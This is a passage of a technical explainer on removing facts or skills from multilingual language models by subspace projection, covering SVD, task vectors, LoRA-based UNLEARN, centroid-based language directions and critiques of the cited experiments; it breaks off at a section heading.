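# Removing a capability from a multilingual language model by subspace projection: how shared and language-specific weight subspaces are found and tested

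## What it means to remove one capability from a multilingual model

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that predicts text in many languages. Its owner sometimes wants to remove a fact or skill it learned during training, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted text, or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Machine unlearning tries to delete such an item without retraining the whole model. One family of methods treats the item as a small set of directions in the model's weights or activations (the lists of numbers passed between layers) and removes those directions with orthogonal projection, an operation from linear algebra.

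In a multilingual model, some of those directions may be shared by all languages and others specific to one. Deleting the shared directions should remove a fact in every language, while deleting the directions specific to Hindi should remove it only in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck (2026) reported both effects in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*.

### Directions, rank and projection

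A layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W (a rectangular grid of numbers) and outputs Wx. In a large model, x has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how deletion works.

Let W have the rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6). The input (2, 1) then gives the output (10, 1). Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

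Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength σ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction u. All the directions have length 1, the v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. In the example, v₁ is (0.6, 0.8), with strength 5, and feeds the first output number, while v₂ is (0.8, −0.6), with strength 1, and feeds the second. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, which is two here. Dropping the weaker piece leaves a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0), which is the closest rank-one matrix to W.

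A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. In a plane, one direction gives a line through the origin. If the columns of a matrix V are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then VVᵀx is the part of x that lies inside the subspace. Deletion subtracts that part, leaving x − VVᵀx. For example, the input (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), so deleting that direction subtracts 2v₁ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6).

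The same operation works on the matrix itself. W(I − VVᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, has the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The input (2, 1) now gives (0, 1) instead of (10, 1). Inputs at right angles to v₁ give the same output as before. For example, (4, −3) still gives (0, 5).

If the 10 was the unwanted fact and the 1 was everything else, this is a perfect removal. Real capabilities are less cleanly separated. Suppose another skill relies on the input (1, 0), which is neither parallel nor perpendicular to v₁. Its output falls from (3, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), so the skill loses most of its signal even though it was not the target. Most of the difficulty in subspace removal comes from overlaps like this one.

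Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient training method that also exposes the directions in which a weight matrix changes. The trainer freezes the matrix W and learns only a correction ΔW = BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means learning 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank of BA cannot exceed 8, so whatever the model learned from the new data lies in at most eight directions of that matrix, which an SVD of BA identifies. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe how their method, UNLEARN, begins similarly by training low-rank layers one at a time on the target data. Low rank is assumed from the start, however, so finding a fact in eight directions does not prove that it needs only eight if the training allowed no more.

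### Forgetting on purpose

An unlearning experiment uses a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. The cleanest procedure would be to train a new model on everything except the forget set, but this is too expensive at the scale of modern models. Most methods therefore continue training the existing model on an objective that Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, write as a forgetting term plus λ times a retaining term. A larger λ gives more weight to retaining than to forgetting. Gradient ascent, the bluntest forgetting term, lowers the probability of the right answers in the forget set. On Meta's Llama 3, it reduced Lizzo and Heck's combined score of general abilities from 0.62 to zero.

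The standard benchmark is TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because these authors do not exist, the model can have learned about them only from the experimenters' training data. The experimenters can also train a comparison model without data on the authors to be forgotten. Several groups have translated TOFU, including Lizzo and Heck, whose version is cTOFU. The target can be broader than a list of facts. For example, *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) uses high-school chemistry as the forget set and history and law as the retain set.

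### What goes wrong with several languages

*μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as a table with a row for each fact and a column for each language. Removing a fact means clearing its whole row. This is hard because experimenters usually work in only a few languages, while the fact has spread to others in which the model was never taught it.

A fact deleted in English can survive in another language. Lizzo and Heck applied UNLEARN to Llama 3 in English and measured forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the edited model with one that never saw the forget set. Anything above 0.1 passes. Forget quality was 0.257 in English and 0.0396 in Hindi written in its native script. The edited model's Hindi answers therefore still differed detectably from those of a model that had never learned the facts, though this alone does not show that a Hindi speaker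 could get the facts back.

Xiang and colleagues measured the answers more directly, by having a second model judge whether each one matched the truth. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, the TOFU facts in one language, unlearned some of them in English, and then asked about those in the original language:

| Language of teaching and questioning | Score before | Change after unlearning in English |
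|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 |
| German | 90 | −41 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 |

Turkish and German share the Latin script with English, unlike Russian and Chinese. Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (*Multilingual Amnesia*, 2026) applied other training-based methods to Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, and found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language where they had induced it. They also warn that a stereotype removed in English can persist in Hindi.

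The opposite failure is damage to the model's general ability in a language. In the Llama 3 case above, the score for general abilities fell by 3% in English, from 0.6227 to 0.6047, but by 31% in Hindi, from 0.4104 to 0.2835. Forgetting in Hindi was also incomplete. Unlearning in one language can also damage others. Farashah and colleagues ran their procedure in ten languages and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In four of the ten runs, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one used for unlearning. For example, unlearning in Hindi raised perplexity most in Farsi.

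### Evidence for an interlingua

Early evidence that languages share some part of a multilingual model came from multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on separate bodies of text in 104 languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) fine-tuned mBERT for a task in one language and found that it could do the task in another, even one written in a different script, though transfer was systematically worse between some pairs of languages. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found the same kind of transfer on five tasks covering 39 languages. These results implied that the model used something common to the languages, but behavioural tests could not show where in the model it was.

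Later work intervened inside the models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few directions ("features") from a large dictionary. They also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from the middle layer of two models. In Llama-3-8B, deleting every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the classifiers' accuracy to 61%, close to guessing. Two languages is a low threshold for calling a feature multilingual, but deleting only the most widely shared quarter of those features still cut accuracy to 64%. This is the nearest thing to a removal test outside the unlearning literature, but it covers only grammar, and the scores measure the classifiers' accuracy, not the model's own answers.

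In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of EuroLLM, a model for mainly European languages, as it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages. When they inserted this average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French, it could produce the French for "mill" instead. An activation tied to particular languages should not have this effect. The space shared across languages appeared early in training, but languages with less training data aligned with it less closely.

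The space that languages share inside a model is probably not just English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on different mixtures of languages and found the most sharing in the middle layers, with more language-specific features in the early and late ones. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern. Sharing may also increase with model size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

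*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) applies the old term "interlingua", meaning a language-neutral intermediate stage in translation, to language models. If a model translates through such a stage, its skill at translating between two languages should depend on its skill in each one separately. Test scores for the two languages explained 73.9% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's translation quality, and adding a term for their interaction raised that only to 74.1%.

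However, the shared space depends on which languages the model was trained on. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared matched models that differed in their second training language and found that the same English concept shifted along contrasts such as individual versus collective, depending on the second language.

This evidence makes a good case that models share representations of grammar and word meaning across languages in their activations. It does not establish Lizzo and Heck's stronger claim that a particular fact, such as an author's birthplace, sits in weight directions common to all languages. They also use "interlingua" more narrowly than Brinton does, to mean the part of one task's weight subspace that the languages have in common. From here on, "shared subspace" refers to that part.

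### Three meanings of "language-specific"

The phrase covers at least three different things, and a removal experiment can easily hit one while aiming at another.

- **One language's share of a stored fact.** This is the language-specific residual: what remains of, say, the Hindi directions for a fact after one takes out the shared subspace. Lizzo and Heck attribute it to script, word-splitting and word forms. Removing it should cost the model that fact in Hindi and little else.
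- **The directions that mark which language is in use.** These form the language-identity subspace, and they carry no particular fact. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, took activations of XLM-R, an older model covering 100 languages, and moved them from one language's region to another's. The share of predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) that belonged to the new language rose from 10% to 47%. Deleting such directions would presumably leave a fact in place but might bring the answer out in the wrong language, and a careless scorer would count that as forgetting.
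- **The parameters a language needs in order to work at all.** The evidence here is indirect. Li and colleagues unlearned chemistry in Llama-3.1-8B by editing an early layer, using English, Spanish and Portuguese data. Chemistry scores fell to 2% or less in all seven languages they tested. But accuracy on the history and law questions also went from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian, against a milder fall from 84% to 63% in English. These are four-option questions, on which guessing would earn about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers in German and Italian altogether. An edit near the output did no such harm, and erased almost nothing.

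### The prediction

The two-sided removal test takes out the shared subspace and each language-specific residual in turn, and measures every language each time. With Hindi as the example, the prediction is:

| Part removed | Target fact in Hindi | Target fact in other languages | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | Lost | Lost | Kept in every language |
| Hindi residual | Lost | Kept | Kept, perhaps slightly lower in Hindi |

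The last column matters because "harm" has two senses in this literature. Lizzo and Heck write in their abstract that removing the shared subspace "harms all languages", which sounds like general damage. In their results, however, every language loses the target fact while general ability stays high.

The table also assumes that the model needs both the shared subspace and the Hindi residual to answer in Hindi, since it predicts that removing either one makes the fact disappear in Hindi. If the shared subspace held the fact and the residual only added some detail, the model should still be able to answer in Hindi without the residual, though perhaps a little worse.

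Destroying the parameters the model needs for Hindi in general would also make the fact unavailable in Hindi and leave it intact in English. Distinguishing this damage from a precise removal of the Hindi residual requires scores for general ability in Hindi, because both give the same results on the target fact.

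## Estimating a task's subspace from weight updates

The most direct way to find the directions that carry a fact is to train the model on that fact and see how its weights change.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the simplest estimate of this kind a task vector. It is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

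Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction, which should make the model worse at the task. In practice, the experimenter adds λτ, where λ is a positive or negative number chosen by trying several values on held-out data.

To test subtraction on language, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector with the same magnitude in every layer changed neither number, so the effect came from the direction of the change and not just its size. Gradient ascent also eliminated toxic outputs, but it made the model useless by pushing perplexity above ten billion.

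The same method can be used for unlearning. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original weights. However, *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning and negation left some of a model's harmful knowledge in place.

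One plausible reason is that the model already knew the material. Further training on familiar facts may mostly make the model more confident or teach it the format of the examples, and those changes may not be where the original training stored the facts. TOFU avoids this problem because the experimenters have a copy of the model from before it learned about the invented authors. Subtracting that copy's weights from the trained model's weights gives the change that stored the facts, along with anything else the training altered. There is usually no such copy for something a model learned during pretraining.

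### From a difference to a basis

A task vector is a list of numbers that gives a single direction in the space of all weights. To get directions within each layer, *Model Merging* (2026) splits the list back into one matrix per layer and applies SVD to each.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the matrix W from the earlier example, with rows (3, 4) and (0.8, −0.6), to one with rows (3.6, 4.8) and (0.88, −0.66). The difference has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.08, −0.06). Its SVD gives two input directions, (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1 and (0.8, −0.6) with strength 0.1. A common measure of importance is the squared strength, or energy. The first direction has about 99% of the total energy (1 of 1.01), so one would keep it as the task subspace and drop the other. The output directions u give a second subspace in the same way.

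*Model Merging* reports that in real models, a small fraction of the directions is enough to reproduce each layer's function closely. But when *AdaRank* (2025) counted the directions that hold 95% of the energy in eight fine-tuned versions of an image model, the count differed considerably between tasks and between the first and last blocks of the network. A fixed cut-off can therefore lose part of one task while including irrelevant directions for another.

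Gradient descent helps explain why so few directions matter. For one training example, it changes a layer's matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where x is the layer's input, g is the error signal at its output and η is the learning rate. Every row of that change is a multiple of x, so over many examples the rows of the total change lie in the span of the inputs. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, use this property to estimate what a model should forget. The property holds only approximately for inputs collected after training, because a layer's inputs shift as earlier layers change. But if the forget set's inputs lie mostly in a few directions, the update should too.

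This complicates multilingual work because an update depends on the text as well as the fact. Hindi and English questions about the same author give the early layers different inputs, so the two updates will differ there even if the model stores the fact only once. Updates can also have components in common when the languages share no facts, because TOFU questions resemble one another in every language and the resulting similarities in the inputs can appear in every update.

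### UNLEARN's identification step

UNLEARN does not compare two versions of a model. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, instead train a new set of matrices on the target task, as follows:

1. Split the task's data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.
2. Discard the model's pretrained weights and give every layer random ones.
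3. Unfreeze the first layer and keep all the others fixed. Write each of its attention matrices, which control how information moves between tokens, as a product T = FG of rank at most k, in the same form as LoRA's BA. This is the "bottleneck".
4. Train F and G to make the correct answers more probable. For a prompt x and answer y, the quantity to maximise is the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the tokens before it.
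5. Stop when the loss on the validation data stops falling. Freeze the layer, move to the next one and repeat.

The result is a matrix T for each attention matrix in the model, and the SVD of T gives the task subspace for that attention matrix. UNLEARN then separates these directions from those of related tasks (subspace discrimination) and subtracts what remains from the pretrained weights.

Lizzo and Heck used k = 16, twice the rank in the earlier LoRA example. At this k, F and G for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix together contain 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the full matrix.

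They train layer by layer because, in their account, early layers hold higher-level semantic information and later ones hold more information specific to a task or fact. The drawback is that the first layer has to learn the task while every layer above it is still random.

### How many directions a task needs

Lizzo and Heck tested how much k matters by varying it from 1 to 32 on Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. They used two question-answering benchmarks: NarrativeQA, about books and film scripts, and NaturalQuestions, whose questions come from Google searches. Using subspace discrimination, they removed the model's ability on each benchmark in turn while trying to preserve its ability on the other.

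| k | NarrativeQA (target) | NaturalQuestions (to keep) | NaturalQuestions (target) | NarrativeQA (to keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.599 | 0.198 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.609 | 0.173 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.624 | 0.152 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.627 | 0.152 | 0.701 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.628 | 0.147 | 0.703 |
| 32 | 0.134 | 0.619 | 0.156 | 0.704 |

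Most of the effect appears at k = 1, which removes 79% of the NarrativeQA score. Results improve slightly up to k = 4 and then stay flat. This improvement could be noise, since the score on IMDB, an unrelated test of judging film reviews, rose from 0.931 at k = 8 to 0.969 at k = 16, about as much as the NarrativeQA score changed between k = 1 and k = 4. But results on both targets improved at each step from k = 1 to k = 4, so the gain is probably real.

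Every attention matrix in every layer has its own four directions, and the experiment targeted whole benchmarks rather than single facts, so the result does not show that a fact occupies four directions. Lizzo and Heck expect the minimum rank to vary slightly with a task's complexity, but this experiment does not test that.

The UNLEARN paper compares its method with three other unlearning methods, but not with subtracting a random matrix of the same rank and size, the kind of control Ilharco and colleagues ran. The scores on unrelated tasks partly make up for this. At k = 1, removing NarrativeQA lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, only from 0.483 to 0.464, so the edit did not simply break the model.

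### The trouble with random starting weights

UNLEARN subtracts T from the pretrained weights, but describes training T in a network without those weights. There is no obvious reason why T should match the pretrained weights.

Two networks can produce identical outputs but represent the same information along different directions. For example, reordering the entries of the activations throughout a network and adjusting the weight matrices to match changes the direction that represents a given fact but leaves the outputs the same. Nothing about training from random weights makes a network likely to end up with the pretrained model's arrangement.

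In the small example, W responds to the input direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5, and that response is the unwanted fact. Suppose the randomly started network learns the same fact with the same strength, but along (0.8, −0.6). Then T has rows (4, −3) and (0, 0), and W − T has rows (−1, 7) and (0.8, −0.6). The input (0.6, 0.8) still produces a 5 in the first output, so subtracting T has not removed the fact. The subtraction has also damaged the response to another input, (0.8, −0.6), by changing its first output from 0 to −5.

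T may also have the wrong scale. Even if its direction is right, its strength might be 2 or 8 instead of 5. Subtracting it would then leave 3 or −3, but removal requires 0.

Yet UNLEARN's results suggest that T does match the pretrained weights. When Lizzo and Heck subtracted the matrices for GSM8K without subspace discrimination, the GSM8K score fell from 0.483 to 0.017, while the NaturalQuestions score stayed at 0.68. Their LEARN variant adds T instead of subtracting it. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, LEARN raised Llama 2 7B's average score from 48.0 to 67.0, compared with 66.8 for ordinary LoRA.

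The LEARN result is harder to explain. LoRA trains its correction on top of the pretrained weights, whereas a matrix from a random network would fit those weights only by chance, and would have to do so in every layer. The experiments may have kept more of the pretrained model than the description suggests, for instance by randomising only F and G. Lizzo and Heck mention that they adapted a LoRA software package to train the bottleneck "from scratch", which could mean this, although it differs from the procedure they wrote down.

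Their later papers leave the question open. Lizzo and Heck (2025), the conference version of the UNLEARN paper, repeats the random start and adds a setting α between 0 and 1, so that the edited weights are W − αT′ − (1 − α)T, where T′ is T after subspace discrimination. Because α and 1 − α sum to one, α blends T′ and T but cannot correct their overall scale, whereas λ can do so for a task vector. The same paper estimates that removing one task at k = 4 would cut the number of parameters by 0.16%. This estimate also assumes that T matches part of W. Subtracting a rank-four matrix reduces the rank of W by four only if the match is exact; otherwise, W − T generally takes as many numbers to store as W.

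In January 2026, Lizzo and Heck wrote of "task-induced updates", a phrase that normally means changes to existing weights. In October 2026, however, they again described training that starts from random weights. The conference paper says the code will be released, and there is also a patent application, *Task-specific modification of pre-trained language models*. The code or the application could show which weights training starts from.

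An experiment could also settle this by estimating the same task's subspace twice, once from random weights and once from the pretrained ones, and measuring the overlap. If the columns of V and U are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, with k directions each, the overlap can be measured as the sum of the squared entries of VᵀU, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 16/4,096 on average, or 0.4%. If the two estimates overlapped no more than that, starting from random weights would not recover the pretrained model's directions.

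### Estimates that start from the pretrained model

Task vectors and LoRA corrections avoid this mismatch because they are changes to the pretrained weights themselves. But any single training run also produces changes unrelated to the task. *NegMerge* (2024) tries to filter these out by fine-tuning the same model several times with different settings and keeping only the entries that have the same sign in every run. Suppose three runs change three weights by (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1, 0.3). The second weight's changes differ in sign, so the method sets that entry to zero and averages the others, which gives (0.4, 0, 0.2). However, zeroing individual entries can raise a matrix's rank, so finding a small subspace would still require SVD afterwards.

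Tang and colleagues' method, Unmerge, needs no fine-tuning on the forget set. It passes the forget set and the retain set through the model once and records the inputs to each layer. The k strongest directions among the forget inputs become the columns of a matrix Q. The total change training made to the layer is τ, and τQQᵀ is the part of τ that acts on those directions. Unmerge starts from this estimate, shrinks it where it would also affect the retain set's inputs, and subtracts the result.

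Computing τ requires the weights from before training. For networks trained from scratch, Tang and colleagues take the starting point to be zero instead of the actual random weights, so τ is the whole trained matrix. Their main experiments are on image classifiers, with only a preliminary one on a language model, Llama-3.2-3B. They also warn that the approach fails when the forget set has no directions of its own, as with a random selection of training examples. This could be a problem for TOFU, because the questions and answers about the authors to be forgotten have the same format as those about the authors to be kept, and the model may not represent the two groups very differently.

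For a multilingual experiment on invented facts, the difference between the model's weights before and after it learned them seems the safest estimate, ideally measured over several training runs. It has the right coordinates and scale, and it is a change that training actually made. But we still can't tell from it which part of the change encodes the fact.

### Directions that unrelated tasks have in common

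Updates for unrelated tasks may overlap, so heavy overlap between the English and Hindi updates is not enough to show that the two languages share the fact.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, collected 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. They put the corresponding matrices side by side, subtracted an average and applied SVD. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from only these directions performed well, even on tasks that weren't used to find them. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

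Complete models showed a similar pattern. Sixteen directions shared by about 500 image classifiers were enough to rebuild five models from outside the collection with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the originals. Fifty versions of LLaMA3-8B also varied mostly along a few directions.

The LoRA result is the most relevant here because a LoRA correction contains only what training changed. Versions of LLaMA3-8B share their pretrained weights, and Kaushik and colleagues subtract an average for each feature, not the average of the whole matrix, so some of the similarity they measure could come from those weights. The LoRA result still needs a check for shared initialization. Standard LoRA starts the matrix A at random values, and if many of the 500 runs used the same values, their A matrices would resemble each other for that reason alone. Kaushik and colleagues say that their theoretical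 analysis does not prove universality, and they leave experiments that isolate the causes to future work.

This is compatible with the results of Ilharco and colleagues, who found that task vectors for different image tasks were close to orthogonal, except when the tasks were similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. The two groups measured different things. For example, an update with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0) is orthogonal to one with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) when each is treated as a list of four numbers. But both respond to the same input direction, (0.6, 0.8), and differ only in which output they change. Unrelated tasks can therefore have orthogonal task vectors and still use the same small set of input directions.

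Some evidence suggests that the strongest directions are also the most likely to interfere with other tasks. *AdaRank* combined several fine-tuned models into one and found that adding a task's top singular component could harm the other tasks more than it helped that task. If that holds for language models, keeping only the top few directions could select the part of an update that is least specific to the task.

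So the overlap between languages needs a better baseline than the 0.4% expected by chance. Almost any two updates to the same model might exceed that. The useful comparison is with other updates to the same model, estimated with the same k and a similar amount of data. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| English and Hindi updates trained on | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The same invented authors | 0.60 |
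| Different invented authors | 0.50 |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.35 |

Of the 0.60 overlap here, 0.35 would come from fine-tuning in general and about 0.15 from the style of the TOFU questions. Only the remaining 0.10 or so would be evidence that English and Hindi share the facts.

In a January 2026 study, Lizzo and Heck contrast each language's target update with updates from unrelated control tasks, which should remove some of the directions common to all fine-tuning. How much this removes would depend on how well a few control tasks represent other tasks. They then plot the remaining directions for Aya-23, a multilingual model, and report substantial overlap between languages as evidence for a shared subspace. But the plot omits the control tasks' directions, so readers can't tell how much overlap would be normal.

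Random starting weights would make the plot even harder to interpret. If each language's matrices started from different random weights, their directions should barely overlap, even for the same facts. Using the same random weights for every language could produce overlap by itself, and training the control tasks from those weights and measuring their overlap would show how large that effect is.

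## Estimating a language subspace from activations

Estimating a subspace from activations takes less compute than estimating it from weight updates, which requires at least one training run. A model produces activations whenever it processes text, so the experimenter only has to record them. Averaging activations over ordinary text in each language gives the language-identity subspace, the directions that mark which language is in use. Activations recorded on a forget set and a retain set can give a task subspace.

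### The centroid method

A hidden state is the list of activations that one layer passes to the next for a single token. The centroid method finds the directions along which hidden states differ between languages:

1. Run the model on many texts in each of L languages, and record one hidden state per text at a chosen layer.
2. Average the hidden states for each language. These averages, or centroids, become the columns of a matrix M.
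3. Split M into a common part and a language part:

M = m1ᵀ + M_sΓᵀ

Here 1 is a vector of L ones, so m1ᵀ repeats the vector m in every column. The columns of M_s are the language directions, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Γ lists how far each language lies along each direction. The common vector m must be orthogonal to all of these directions.

The experimenter subtracts the average centroid from every column, takes the SVD of the result, and keeps the r left singular vectors with the largest singular values as the columns of M_s. The common vector m is the average centroid minus its projection onto the column space of M_s. The L centered centroids span at most L − 1 dimensions, so r is at most L − 1.

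Suppose two languages have the centroids (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and they deviate from it by (0, 1) and (0, −1). The only language direction is therefore (0, 1), and m is (2, 0). A text in the first language with the hidden state (2.5, 0.8) projects to (2.5, 0). The projection removes the language marker but keeps the 0.5 difference from the centroids' first entry, which could carry the text's content.

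The projection can also delete something the languages share. If the centroids were (2, 3) and (2, 1), the language direction and m would be the same as before, but the second entry would normally be positive in both languages. Projection sets it to 0, which is typical of neither language, and later layers may handle such an unusual input badly. Setting the entry to 2, the average of the two centroids' values, would avoid this.

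### What the language directions contain

The split comes from *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2022). They worked with encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector, and wanted sentences with the same meaning to have similar vectors in every language. They estimated the language directions from 10,000 web sentences per language, without translations.

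They then matched sentences in 36 languages with their English translations by choosing the closest vector. Removing the language directions raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1% for XLM-R and from 37.5% to 44.6% for mBERT. Accuracy barely changed for LaBSE, an encoder already trained on translation pairs.

Subtracting each language's own centroid, an older method, brought XLM-R only to 61.1%. Like projection, this makes the centroids coincide, but it leaves the differences between texts in the same language intact. Projection also removes those differences where they lie along a language direction. That helped here, but it means projection removes more than the identity of the language. Similarities between languages along the removed directions correlated with similarities in their grammar (0.69 for mBERT), while those in the remaining part of the activations did not (−0.27).

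The choice of text used to estimate the directions seems to matter little. When finding answers in a pool of 11 languages, a version of mBERT scored 23.4 before removal, 45.9 after removing directions estimated from web text, and 46.4 after removing directions estimated from Wikipedia. The number of directions removed matters more. Removing all of them was best for matching translations, but XLM-R classified product reviews in four languages slightly better with two directions removed than with three.

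Chang and colleagues used SVD on each of 88 languages separately to find the directions along which XLM-R's hidden states vary within that language. The median language had 335 such directions out of 768. Projecting a language's hidden states onto its own directions, measured from its own centroid, raised perplexity slightly. Using another language's directions and centroid raised it far more. With the other language's directions but the original centroid, the increase was only moderate in the middle layers. So in those layers, languages vary in similar ways and differ mainly in where their centroids lie, as the centroid method assumes.

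Separating many languages takes more than one direction. Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings*, trained simple classifiers to identify languages from mBERT's activations. The useful information was spread over about 100 dimensions, roughly the number of languages in the model. This match is partly a result of their methods, which could not have found many more directions than languages. But directions beyond about the hundredth were no more useful than random ones.

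### Weakening the language directions in reasoning models

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, applied the method to text-generating models. They hypothesized that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning, so weakening them should improve answers. They tested ten open models in 11 languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili.

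They estimated the language directions from 7,500 maths problems, machine-translated into the other ten languages, using the hidden state of each problem's last token. Because every language had the same problems, differences in topic could not affect the centroids. While the model read a prompt, they replaced each hidden state h with

h − λM_sM_sᵀh

(The paper prints M_sᵀM_s, which has the wrong dimensions to multiply h.) A λ of 1 deletes the language component. In the main experiments, λ was between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers, so the intervention weakened the component by at most 40%. With λ = 0.4, the earlier hidden state (2.5, 0.8) becomes (2.5, 0.48).

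In the upper layers they did the reverse, which they call re-injection, to keep the model answering in the language of the question. They set λ between −0.4 and 0, which strengthens the language component. For example, at λ = −0.4, (2.5, 0.8) becomes (2.5, 1.12).

Average accuracy rose for every model on all three benchmarks: MGSM (school maths problems), XWinograd (working out what an ambiguous word refers to) and M-MMLU (exam questions on many subjects).

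| Model | MGSM, 11 languages | XWinograd, 5 languages | M-MMLU, 8 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.36 → 58.51 | 65.07 → 70.18 | 52.62 → 56.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.82 → 70.76 | 68.13 → 74.00 | 61.25 → 63.88 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 68.11 → 69.67 | 69.97 → 73.42 | 58.12 → 61.75 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79.56 → 80.04 | 83.09 → 84.83 | 71.19 → 71.69 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.15 → 85.42 | 85.14 → 87.99 | 73.94 → 76.19 |
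| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.11 → 58.51 | 50.06 → 53.90 | 41.63 → 45.50 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.69 → 48.19 | 63.93 → 65.49 | 48.50 → 52.50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.24 → 67.24 | 81.16 → 83.50 | 68.13 → 71.06 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.64 → 71.16 | 81.99 → 83.00 | 69.94 → 73.56 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31 → 84.62 | 86.79 → 88.21 | 76.25 → 79.06 |

The gains are probably real but smaller than they look. Zhao and colleagues searched for the λ values that gave the best results, and they don't mention using a separate set of questions for the search. Because the range included λ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, the search could produce small gains by chance. They also don't report a comparison with random directions. But strengthening the language component in the middle layers lowered maths scores, as one would expect if these directions interfere with reasoning.

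Scores for single languages are less reliable. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so when R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's Swahili score rose from 3.2 to 6.4, it solved 16 problems instead of 8. The unmodified Qwen-2.5-3B scores 60.8 in Russian in one of the paper's tables and 71.2 in another, so its gain is either 12.8 points or 2.4. Some scores also fell, such as Qwen-2.5-7B's in Bengali, from 67.6 to 64.4.

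In a separate comparison with further training on MGSM, weakening the language directions raised Qwen-2.5-3B's average score from 55.78 to 59.02. Reinforcement learning instead raised it to 60.33, while fine-tuning on translated solutions lowered it to 49.09.

Stronger removal shifted the models towards English. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the hidden states of other languages, including Chinese, moved closer to those of English, and the model increasingly answered in English whatever the question's language. The effect was strongest in languages with less training data. With QwQ-32B, the share of Thai questions answered in Thai fell from about 90% to below 40%, although accuracy in Thai rose by more than ten points.

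### Why this does not test one language's residual

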